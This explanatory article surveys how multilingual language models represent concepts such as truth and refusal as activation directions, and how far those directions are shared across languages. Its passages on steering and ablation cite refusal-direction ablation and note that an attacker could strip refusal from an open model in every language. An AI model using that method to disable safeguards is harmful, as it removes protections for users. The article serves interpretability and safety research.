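# Concept directions in multilingual language models: what languages share and what they do not

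## Concept directions and the question of language

A concept direction is a vector in a large language model's activation space along which inputs that have some property differ from inputs that lack it. Researchers have looked for such directions for truth, sentiment, the refusal of harmful requests and many other concepts. They use these directions to read what a model represents and to change how it behaves. A multilingual model handles many languages with one set of weights, and it could use the same direction for a concept in every language or a different direction in each. The methods for finding out which it does come from general research on how language models compute.

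### From a sentence to an answer

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple false statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to study truth inside language models. A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. All embeddings within a model have the same length. That length ranges from 3,072 to 8,192 numbers across the eight models that *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) compared as judges of factual claims in eight languages.

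The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the positions of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes every position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, so that after layer l the vector at a given position is

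h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the vector that the stream holds for one token at one layer. Because attention reaches only backwards, only activations near the end of a sentence can draw on all of it, so Marks and Tegmark take theirs at the closing punctuation mark.

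After the last layer the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The step from final activation to answer is the read-out. For a prompt that asks for a one-word verdict on a claim, Ahmad and colleagues write it as the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE:

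s = (w_TRUE − w_FALSE) · h_L

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The model's own answer therefore depends only on where its final activation lies along one particular direction, and other information in that activation doesn't affect it.

### Truth as a direction

The idea that a concept might correspond to a direction dates back to word vectors from 2013, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result close to "Paris", as if the difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" stood for "capital of". The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to language models in general. In its simplest form, it holds that a model encodes a feature along a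 single direction. If truth is such a feature, there is a vector d whose dot product with the model's hidden state, d · h, is higher for true statements than for false ones.

The most direct way to look for d is to collect activations for many statements of each kind and subtract the averages:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ is the mean activation of the false ones, and d is the difference-in-means direction. Averaging cancels most other differences between statements, such as which city they name, if those features occur about equally in both sets. If the true statements were longer, d would point partly along length. Marks and Tegmark limit this risk with templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, instead match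 a pleased message with an annoyed one on the same topic and subtract the activations within each pair before averaging.

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a probability, here the probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b on labelled statements, usually by logistic regression, and the experimenter then tests the probe on statements not used in training. The vector w is itself a direction. The language model only supplies activations for this training. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies this separation between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method.

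Difference in means and logistic regression can find different vectors. Marks and Tegmark describe such a case, illustrated here with simple numbers. Suppose that truth moves activations along the horizontal axis, so that true statements start from (1, 0) and false ones from (−1, 0), and that an unrelated feature adds a widely varying multiple of (1, 1) to both. The difference in means is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis. Logistic regression finds a vector near (1, −1), which separates the statements most cleanly because it is perpendicular to the unrelated feature. This vector classifies statements better than the truth axis does, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth changes the activation. This complicates comparisons between languages, because two languages could share a truth axis exactly and still yield different probe weights if their unrelated features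 differ. Some studies, such as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), compute both kinds of direction.

### Comparing two languages

Comparing concept directions across languages requires the same content in each language, so researchers usually use parallel text. If the English statements concern geography and the Arabic ones medicine, a difference between their directions may come from the topic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages. Translation introduces errors and can leave features of the original in the result, so Said and colleagues also had native speakers write messages without seeing any English. When a claim appears in the English training set, its translation must not appear in the Arabic test set, so Ahmad and colleagues keep each claim on the same side of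 the split in every language.

The same authors give an invented example small enough to work through by hand. Two coordinates matter, and the model's read-out is the first.

| | True claims | False claims | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Arabic | (4, 7), (6, 7) | (4, 3), (6, 3) | (0, 4) |

Cosine similarity compares the two directions themselves. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

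cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and a negative value that they partly oppose each other. In the example it is 0. Real values mostly fall between 0 and 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two vectors drawn at random usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.3 would be well above chance but still far from 1. Real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions, which can raise the chance level. Sampling error in the two estimates may also lower the cosine, and something both datasets share, such as a link between the concept and sentence length, may raise it.

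A transfer test checks whether a direction found in one language is useful in another. The experimenter trains a probe on English activations and applies it unchanged to Arabic ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The English probe in the example uses the first coordinate, where the true Arabic claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false ones. One of the four possible pairings is in the right order, one is in the wrong order and two are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. A probe trained on Arabic would use the second coordinate and reach an AUROC of 1.

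AUROC has an advantage over plain accuracy here because it doesn't depend on the probe's cut-off. Suppose the example is changed so that Arabic differs from English only by a shift, with true claims at (7, 1) and (7, −1) and false ones at (3, 1) and (3, −1). The English probe, whose cut-off is zero, would then classify every Arabic claim as true. Its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUROC would be 1 because it would still rank every true claim above every false one. The errors come from the distance between the two languages' average activations, since the direction of truth is the same in both.

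Good transfer does not prove that two languages share a direction. If the Arabic true claims are at (7, 7) and the false ones at (3, 3), the cosine with the English direction is only 0.71, but the English probe still ranks every true claim above every false one. It needs only some overlap with the Arabic direction and little interference. A probe can also score well without detecting truth if the wording gives the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes using as a floor the score of a classifier that sees only the words, trained on the source dataset and tested on the target. Between languages in different scripts, such a classifier has little to use apart from digits, punctuation and the occasional name, so wording is a less likely explanation for transfer from English to Arabic than for transfer between two English datasets.

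Cosine similarity and transfer both measure what an observer can read from activations, but the model may never use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights for these values are 0, 1 and 0. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first value, but deleting that value does not change the output. Truth in some language could likewise be present in the activations but unused. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

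To find out about use, the experimenter has to intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations; ablation removes whatever part of them lies along it:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (d̂ · h) d̂, where d̂ is d scaled to length 1

The number α sets the strength. Following earlier work on refusal in English, Wang and colleagues add the vector at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and token position. In the cross-language version of either test, the direction comes from one language and the prompt is in another. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has causal influence in the second language too.

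Steering can work across languages even when they represent truth differently. In the original example, adding the English direction (4, 0) to an Arabic claim raises its read-out by 4 and pushes the verdict towards "true", although truth in Arabic lies entirely on the other axis. This can happen because steering acts on a later computation that all the languages share, whatever each does before that point. Ablation addresses the question more directly, since it removes something the model itself produced and shows whether the behaviour depended on it. Either intervention can also damage the model, so experimenters compare its effect with that of random directions of the same size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also interpret a change of verdict only where the model still gives a well-formed True or False.

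### The possible answers

If a model used one direction per concept for all languages, cosines between the languages' directions would be close to 1 apart from sampling error, probes would transfer without loss, and a steering vector would work equally well whatever language it came from. If it used a separate direction for each language, cosines would be near 0 and transferred probes would have an AUROC near 0.5, even where each language's own probe did well. The remaining possibility is that each language's direction combines a shared part with a part of its own. Cosines would then be intermediate, and probes would transfer with some loss. Directions in this case could be almost identical across languages or barely overlap, so the useful question is usually how much the languages share. The answer may also change with the concept and the layer.

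Sharing between languages also need not be symmetrical. Wang and colleagues distinguish the English-centric hypothesis that a direction learned in English works in other languages from the universal hypothesis that directions learned in any language the model handles are roughly interchangeable. Experiments that use only directions learned in English cannot tell these apart, so directions learned in other languages, such as German or Thai, also have to be tested across languages.

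### Directions built in English

Researchers have mostly built probes and steering vectors from English data. Marks and Tegmark's statements are in English, for example, and Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on the internal mechanisms of refusal as predominantly English. But people use language models around the world. Ahmad and colleagues cite a survey of 48 markets in which 10% of adults used an AI chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. A developer who trains a probe on English to flag false statements and then runs it on Turkish conversations is assuming that the direction also works in Turkish. If it doesn't, the probe's output may not reveal the failure.

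The tools for finding directions can carry the same bias. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few interpretable features, favour features common in English when trained on English alone. It also argues that the vectors built from them for switching a model's output language are brittle. Sharing directions across languages can both help and harm safety. If all languages shared a refusal direction, one safeguard built in English would protect users in every language, but an attacker who ablated that direction from an open model would also disable refusal in every language.

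Languages also differ in how much text is available to train a model. A high-resource language has abundant digital text and good language tools, while a low-resource language has little of either. Wang and colleagues count English, French and Chinese as high-resource and place Polish, Thai and Yoruba among the mid- and low-resource languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) puts Arabic and Hindi in its high group, Bengali and Czech in the middle and Albanian in the low one. The labels reflect text and tools rather than numbers of speakers (Bengali has far more speakers than Czech), and are only a rough guide to what a particular model saw in training. Because labelled examples are also scarce in low-resource languages, developers have the most reason to borrow an English direction where they have the least data to check it.

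## How a direction divides into shared and language-specific parts

Two languages can share part of a concept direction, and some simple algebra shows how much. Suppose a model reads a claim in language L, and let y be +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The additive model writes the activation as a sum of three terms:

h = m_L + (y/2) d_L + r

The language mean m_L is the average activation over text in language L. The middle term is the concept content, and the remainder r covers everything else about the claim, such as its topic and length. If r averages to zero among both the true and the false claims, subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives d_L, because m_L is in both and cancels. A language's difference-in-means direction therefore doesn't depend on its mean activation.

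The direction itself then divides in two:

d_L = g + s_L

The shared component g is the same in every language compared, and the language-specific component s_L differs from one language to the next.

### Estimating the shared component

An experimenter can measure each d_L but neither of its parts. The usual estimate of g is the average over n languages:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ d_L = g + (1/n) Σ s_L

If the language-specific components point in unrelated directions, they shrink in the average and ĝ approaches g as n grows. The result depends on which languages are averaged. A component found only in French, Spanish and Italian would count as shared in an average of those three, but as mostly language-specific if Thai, Swahili and Korean were added. The average also keeps any confound common to all the languages, such as sentence length.

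Suppose that g has length 1 and that each s_L has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to g and to every other s_L. Each direction then has a squared length of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The dot product of two languages' directions is 1, since only g contributes, and their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.80. In an average of four languages, the specific components have a combined squared length of only 4 × 0.25/16 = 0.0625. The cosine between that average and the direction of a fifth language is

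1 / (√1.0625 × √1.25) = 0.87

Even g would have a cosine of 0.89 with the fifth language's direction, so four languages already come close to the limit. Under these assumptions, the cosine between two languages' directions also equals the shared fraction of their squared length, which is 80% here.

The average must exclude the fifth language. Otherwise, ĝ contains one-fifth of s_5 and the cosine rises to 0.92, which is higher than g itself could give. The error is worse when the languages share little. Five perpendicular directions of equal length have no shared component, yet each has a cosine of 0.45 with the average of all five. Leaving the target language out gives the correct value of 0. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call external tools, follows this rule by pooling directions from Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and testing them on Arabic, which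 was not used to build or validate them.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested the two parts separately. They computed difference-in-means directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages by contrasting figurative sentences with plain image captions. Then they asked four models to continue a caption and counted how often the intended figure of speech appeared. Qwen3-8B produced it in 10.2% of English continuations without steering and in 21.9% with the English directions. Steering with the average of the other languages' directions raised the rate to 29.8%. When they removed the component along that average from the English directions and steered with the remainder, the rate was 8.6%.

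The average of the other languages' directions matched or beat a language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, while the remainder was weaker than the language's own direction in all 24. The remainder still had some effect. When Liu and colleagues also separated the four figures of speech, it exceeded unsteered generation in 52 of 88 cases. It is less clear what the shared component represents. In English and Chinese, averages built from the wrong figures of speech also raised the rate, so some of the shared component may be a general contrast between figurative writing and captions. Steering still worked on average when they replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, which suggests that the captions are not the whole explanation.

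Sampling error complicates this split. Each measured direction is g + s_L + e_L, where g is the shared part, s_L is the part specific to language L, and e_L is the error. Because the error is unrelated between languages, it looks like a language-specific component. If it is large enough, there is no reliable direction to divide. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages on the model XGLM-1.7B. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than guessing even on the language they were trained on, so poor transfer to or from those four is not evidence of separate directions. Excluding them reduced the share of variation in transfer explained by the distance between languages from 44% to 22%.

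### Offset, gain and rotation

Under the additive model, a second language can differ from English in three ways. If its activations have a different mean, the difference is an offset. If its language-specific component lies along the shared direction, it lengthens or shortens that direction, which is a change of gain. If the component is perpendicular to the shared direction, it turns that direction, which is a rotation. To see the effect of each, suppose true English claims project to 1 on the English direction and false ones to −1, so an English probe has its cut-off at 0.

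With an offset of 1.5, the second language's true claims project to 2.5 and its false ones to 0.5. As with the shifted Arabic claims in the previous section, the English probe classifies all of them as true although its AUROC is 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.5 fixes this, and unlabelled claims are enough to find that value if about half of them are true. Steering shifts claims by the same distance in both languages, but if the later layers also use a cut-off of 0, a true claim has to move 2.5 units to cross it in the second language, compared with 1 in English. Ablation sets every projection to 0, which is halfway between the classes in English but below even the false claims in the second language. If later layers treat 1.5 as the midpoint for that language, ablation pushes all its claims towards "false" as well as erasing the difference between true and false ones. Setting the projection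 to 1.5 instead avoids this side effect.

A gain of one half puts true claims at 0.5 and false ones at −0.5. The English cut-off is still right, but the narrower gap matters once individual claims scatter around these values. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the English gap of 2 gives an AUROC of 1.00 to two decimals and the halved gap gives 0.92. If the scatter is equal in all directions, a probe trained on the second language does no better, because the signal itself is weak. Steering with the full English difference moves a claim by twice that language's gap, so a strength tuned in English may be too high. Scaling every vector to length 1, as Liu and colleagues do, removes differences in gain from the vectors being compared. Ablation works equally well at any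 gain, since it removes the whole component along the direction.

If the second language's direction is rotated 60 degrees from the English direction, the gap along it is still 2, but the gap along the English direction is 2 × cos 60° = 1. The English probe therefore again has an AUROC of 0.92. A probe trained on the second language now reaches 1.00, so comparing the two probes distinguishes a rotation from a weak signal. An English steering vector moves a claim only half as far along the second language's direction as along the English direction. Ablating the English direction leaves a gap of 2 × sin 60° = 1.73, enough for a new probe to separate the classes almost perfectly. Whether the behaviour survives the ablation depends on which direction the later layers use.

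| | True, false on the English direction | Cosine with English | AUROC, English probe | AUROC, own probe | Gap left after ablating the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Offset of 1.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gain of one half | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rotation of 60° | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

Cosine similarity detects only the rotation. Two languages can have a cosine of 1 and still need different cut-offs and different steering strengths.

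### Subtracting language means

The simplest correction for an offset is to subtract each language's mean from its activations. Researchers first studied this in encoder models such as mBERT and XLM-R, which learn to fill in masked words using the words on both sides. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) proposed in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. They reasoned that frequent function words and structures dominate a language's mean, while the content that varies between sentences largely cancels out.

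They tested this by searching for each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates and choosing the one with the most similar vector. Subtracting the means raised average accuracy from 78% to 84% in mBERT and from 88% to 92% in XLM-R. A linear map fitted to translated sentences reached 98% in mBERT and over 99% in XLM-R, so a good deal of the mismatch between languages was not a constant offset.

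Their test of language identification supports the same conclusion. A linear classifier identified a sentence's language, out of 73, from mBERT's vectors with 96% accuracy before subtraction and 85% after. For an older type of word vector that ignores context, subtraction reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance for the 44 languages in that test. Language was close to a pure offset in those older vectors, but in mBERT it also affected the shape of the distribution around the mean.

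In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) described each of 88 languages in XLM-R by the mean of its activations and the directions in which they vary most. Together these define an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin. The median language's subspace had 335 of the model's 768 dimensions. Projecting one language's activations onto another's subspace made the model's predictions much worse, but the damage in the middle layers was only moderate when they first moved the subspace to pass through the original language's mean. After this shift, the average remaining difference between subspaces in layers six to eleven of twelve was equivalent to a rotation of less than 5 degrees or a scaling of less than 1.6 times.

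Adding the difference between the two languages' means, m_B − m_A, to activations in language A made the model predict more words from language B. When Chang and colleagues combined this shift with projection onto B's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%.

The rotation of less than 5 degrees describes the overall spread of text, so it doesn't show that individual concept directions are almost identical across languages. Truth may account for very little of that spread, and its direction could rotate much further without changing the spread noticeably. Chang and colleagues also point out that two languages can have the same distribution along an axis while the model uses that axis for different features. Their sample probably makes the model look better than a more balanced one would, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are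 African.

Subtracting each language's mean cannot correct a rotation or a change of gain, because it moves true and false claims by the same amount and leaves d_L unchanged. In the previous section's invented example, where truth lies on the first axis in English and on the second in Arabic, the subtraction brings the two languages' averages together, but an English probe still performs at chance on Arabic claims. To correct the rest, Ahmad and colleagues fit a rotation to translated claims.

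### Removing a language subspace

Subtraction also requires knowing which language a text is in. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, avoid this by removing the directions along which language means differ. They write each mean as

m_L ≈ μ + M_s γ_L

where μ is common to all languages, the columns of M_s are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and γ_L gives the position of language L along them. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, finds the best fit with μ perpendicular to those directions. The means of n languages differ along at most n − 1 directions, which is why the subspace is low-rank: it takes up few of the model's dimensions. The correction is then the same for every text:

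h′ = h − M_s M_sᵀ h

Removing the subspace ablates several directions at once, which can damage the concept. If a concept direction of length 1 has a cosine of 0.6 with one of the removed directions and 0 with the others, its length falls to 0.8. If only the language-specific component overlaps with the subspace, removing the subspace makes the languages' concept directions more alike.

Xie and colleagues computed the means from 10,000 web sentences per language and searched for translations in 36 languages. Accuracy in mBERT was 37.5% originally, 39.6% after subtracting the means and 44.6% after removing the subspace. In XLM-R the figures were 57.7%, 61.1% and 65.1%. The method made almost no difference to LaBSE, a model trained on translated pairs, which already scored 95.5%.

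Removing language directions helped much less for the concept of sentiment. A sentiment classifier was trained on English product reviews and tested on reviews in English, French, German and Japanese. With XLM-R, average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.4% when two language directions were removed, but was only 81.3% when the full set was removed. Accuracy was already near 80% before any removal, so offsets had probably not been a serious obstacle, and removing the full set may also have removed some information about sentiment. The removed part also contained grammatical information. Languages that were more similar within it tended to have more similar syntax, with a correlation of 0.69 in mBERT and 0.75 in XLM-R, so the same correction could harm a direction for a grammatical concept.

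Removing language directions also worked better than shifting means in a recent comparison on speech models. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) set a classifier's cut-off on some languages to detect a chosen share of speakers with Parkinson's, then applied it to a new language. The classifier consistently detected a smaller share than intended, even after shifting the means had brought the languages closer together. Cut-offs chosen on the training languages were usable in the new one once the language directions were removed.

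### Language means in generative models

Later work found that language means also have causal effects in models that generate text. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and added the language vector to activations at selected positions in the prompt. On school mathematics in 12 languages, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.2% when the examples were in the question's language. Accuracy was 62.4% with random vectors of the same length and 63.6% with vectors from the most similar other language. Much of the improvement therefore depended on using the right language's vector, although Kirtane and Huang also tuned the layer, strength and position for each language on separate questions.

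The difference between language means may be concentrated in relatively few of a model's coordinates. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) used about 50 sentences per language to find the 400 coordinates, out of 4,096 in Llama2-7B, where the means differed most. Overwriting these coordinates at a single layer with scaled averages from the target language switched the output to that language and largely preserved its meaning. Changing more coordinates made the switch more reliable but reduced translation quality, so the selected coordinates may also hold some meaning. French and Spanish shared 152 of their 400 coordinates, and Chinese and Japanese shared 193, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Related languages thus seem to share some of what distinguishes them from other languages.

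### What the additive model leaves out

The additive model assumes that a concept has one direction in each language, but some features have no such direction. Chang and colleagues found that XLM-R encodes a token's position in the text along curves, spirals and rings, in much the same way for every language. A difference in means can miss such structures. If true claims lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and false ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both classes average to (0, 0), so d_L is zero even though a curved boundary would separate them. Two languages could share this arrangement exactly, and the additive model would not detect it.

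Other concepts may need several dimensions. Suppose a model refuses violent requests along one axis and fraudulent requests along another, identically in English and Thai. If 80% of the English examples are violent and 80% of the Thai ones are fraudulent, the difference-in-means directions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with a cosine of only 0.47. Splitting these directions into shared and language-specific parts would make the difference between them look language-specific, although the two languages use the same plane in the same way. Parallel text prevents this error by keeping the mix of topics equal. Even then, one direction per language can't describe the whole plane, so the experimenter has to compare subspaces.

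The model also describes only one layer at a time. Later layers are nonlinear, so an offset at one layer can become a change of gain or a rotation at a later one. In the method that Ahmad and colleagues tested on real models, the shift accounted for 43% of the improvement and the rotation for 74%. These shares add up to 117%, so the effects of the two corrections on the final answer are not additive.

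## Evidence for a shared concept space in the middle layers

The additive model describes a single layer, but a model handles language differently from layer to layer. In a widely held account, early layers map the input from its own language into a space that all languages share, middle layers process its meaning there, and late layers map the result into the output language. For example, a model completing the French for "the opposite of small is" would first reach the concept SMALL, then the concept LARGE, and only near the end the word "grand". *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies from 2024 and 2025 that propose some version of this account.

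A model that shares concepts across languages would not have to learn each concept anew in every language. But Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model could also keep a separate region of activation space for each language. If the space is shared, two languages' directions for a concept should be most alike in the middle layers and less alike near the input and output. There would be no reason to expect them to be alike at any layer if each language had its own region.

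### Reading the middle layers through the output vocabulary

A model normally computes next-token probabilities only from its final activation. The logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the same read-out to an earlier one:

p_l = softmax(W h_l)

W is the model's output matrix, and p_l is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2, a 2023 family of models trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. A typical translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" ("flower") and an opening quotation mark. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. All 139 Chinese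 words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of each Chinese word and its English translation at every layer.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, even when the prompt contained no English. The probability of the Chinese word overtook it late and rose steeply over the last five layers. The pattern held in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and with German, French and Russian in place of Chinese.

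Wendler and colleagues were cautious about concluding that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, solves the task in English and translates the answer back, because the lens detects only the part of an activation that affects token scores. They measured how strongly activations align with the vocabulary vectors, relative to how strongly those vectors align with one another. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this measure stayed near 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to about 30% as the prediction switched from English to Chinese. Much of a middle-layer activation therefore points in directions that the lens does not detect, which may hold context, the required output language or intermediate results.

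An invented example shows how an English word can rank first in the middle layers without any translation into English. Let the first coordinate stand for the concept FLOWER and the second for language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. Suppose the vocabulary vector is (2, 1) for "flower" and (1, −1) for the Chinese word. A middle-layer activation of (3, 0) has no language component, but it gives "flower" a logit of 6 and the Chinese word a logit of 3, which makes "flower" e³, or about 20, times as probable. "Flower" leads only because its vocabulary vector has the larger concept component. If the late layers add (0, −3), the logits become 3 and 6, and the Chinese word leads by the same factor. Wendler and colleagues similarly explain their results by proposing that Llama-2 works with concepts, which its heavy exposure to English has placed closer to English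 words than to words in other languages.

Tokenization also affects the result. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English word, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability usually still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The model may thus rely less on English as an intermediate step when a language has its own token for a concept.

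Wu and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends from word puzzles to ordinary text. They gave the English-dominated Llama-3 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. Neither token was readable above chance in the early layers. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English token was more probable.

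They also compared whole activations, which does not rely on the output vocabulary. For 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' activations at each layer. They then subtracted the average for sentences that were not translations of each other, because unrelated activations can also have high cosine similarity. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, and this held in four models with very different mixtures of training languages.

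The name "semantic hub" comes from neuroscience, where one theory holds that a region of the temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and other senses. Wu and colleagues found similar convergence for computer code, images, sound and arithmetic. Llama-3's activations for "5+3" resembled those for "two plus six" more than those for expressions with a different value. Matching each numeral with its English name cannot explain this similarity, so the middle layers seem to represent something about the result.

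### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching changes a model's computation, which the logit lens only observes. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, saves an activation, and writes it over the corresponding activation while the model processes a target prompt. If the output changes, the copied activation carried information that caused the change.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this method to word translation in Llama 2 7B. In their example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for BOOK, and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for LEMON. For 200 pairs of prompts, they copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt, an opening quotation mark, to the last token of the target prompt, one layer at a time.

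| Layer copied | Most probable output | Information the copy supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese | Neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian | Output language |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian | Output language and concept |

So at this position, the model determines the output language several layers before it determines the concept. In layers 12 to 16, the language can change while the concept stays the same.

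This result had two possible explanations. The model might represent BOOK in the same way whether it read the German or the French word, and represent the language separately. Or it might represent each language's word differently and use a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages. To distinguish between these, Dumas and colleagues now took activations from the last token of the word for BOOK itself and averaged them across five source prompts, which translated the word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then wrote the average over the activations of the word for LEMON in the target prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones.

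If concept and language are separate parts of an activation, the concept part survives averaging across languages, just as the shared component of a direction does. If each language has its own representation of BOOK, the average matches none of them, and the model's procedure for translating French into Chinese should work poorly on it. Averaging across languages made the Chinese word for BOOK more probable than copying the activation from a single source prompt did. Averaging five prompts that used the same pair of languages with different worked examples gave no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages outweigh one whose word does not lead the model to the right concept.

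The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. When Dumas and colleagues inserted the averages into a prompt that asked for a definition instead of a translation, the model wrote definitions at least as close to dictionary entries as those it wrote when given the word itself.

These results show that languages share a component the model can use, but they do not rule out other differences between the languages' representations of a word. Averaging would help even if each language also had its own component, since unrelated components shrink in an average. The gain therefore fits a mixture of shared and language-specific parts just as well as a purely shared concept. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways. They tested simple nouns, most of them easy to picture, and did not test words that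 have no equivalent in many languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

In 2026, Körner and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 400 nouns on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They judged the complete word the model produced because a wrong word can begin with the correct token, as "organ" and "organizer" may share their first token. For French-to-English prompts, they averaged activations from 42 other language pairs, none of which included English or French. For most of the language pairs they tested, the model was at least as accurate with the averaged activation as in ordinary translation.

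They also read the outputs by hand and found that some of the gain did not come from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the reference answer was "attorney". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and as "attorney" with patching, because the other languages use different words for the two meanings. Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow" in the same way. With patching, the model also translated French "tour" as "tower" instead of copying it unchanged. These shifts still require a meaning that the languages share, but they make accuracy gains a poor measure of how good the shared representation is. Wrong outputs after patching were more often related to the intended word, as "dress" is to "skirt", than unrelated to it.

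### Shared features for grammar

Both the lens and patching depend on tasks with a known answer. A sparse autoencoder searches activations for directions without labels. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) v_i

where b is a constant vector, each v_i is a feature direction of length 1, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature in x. Training rewards an accurate approximation and keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. Individual coordinates are harder to interpret. One documented example responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The experimenter then has to find out what each feature means by looking at the text that activates it.

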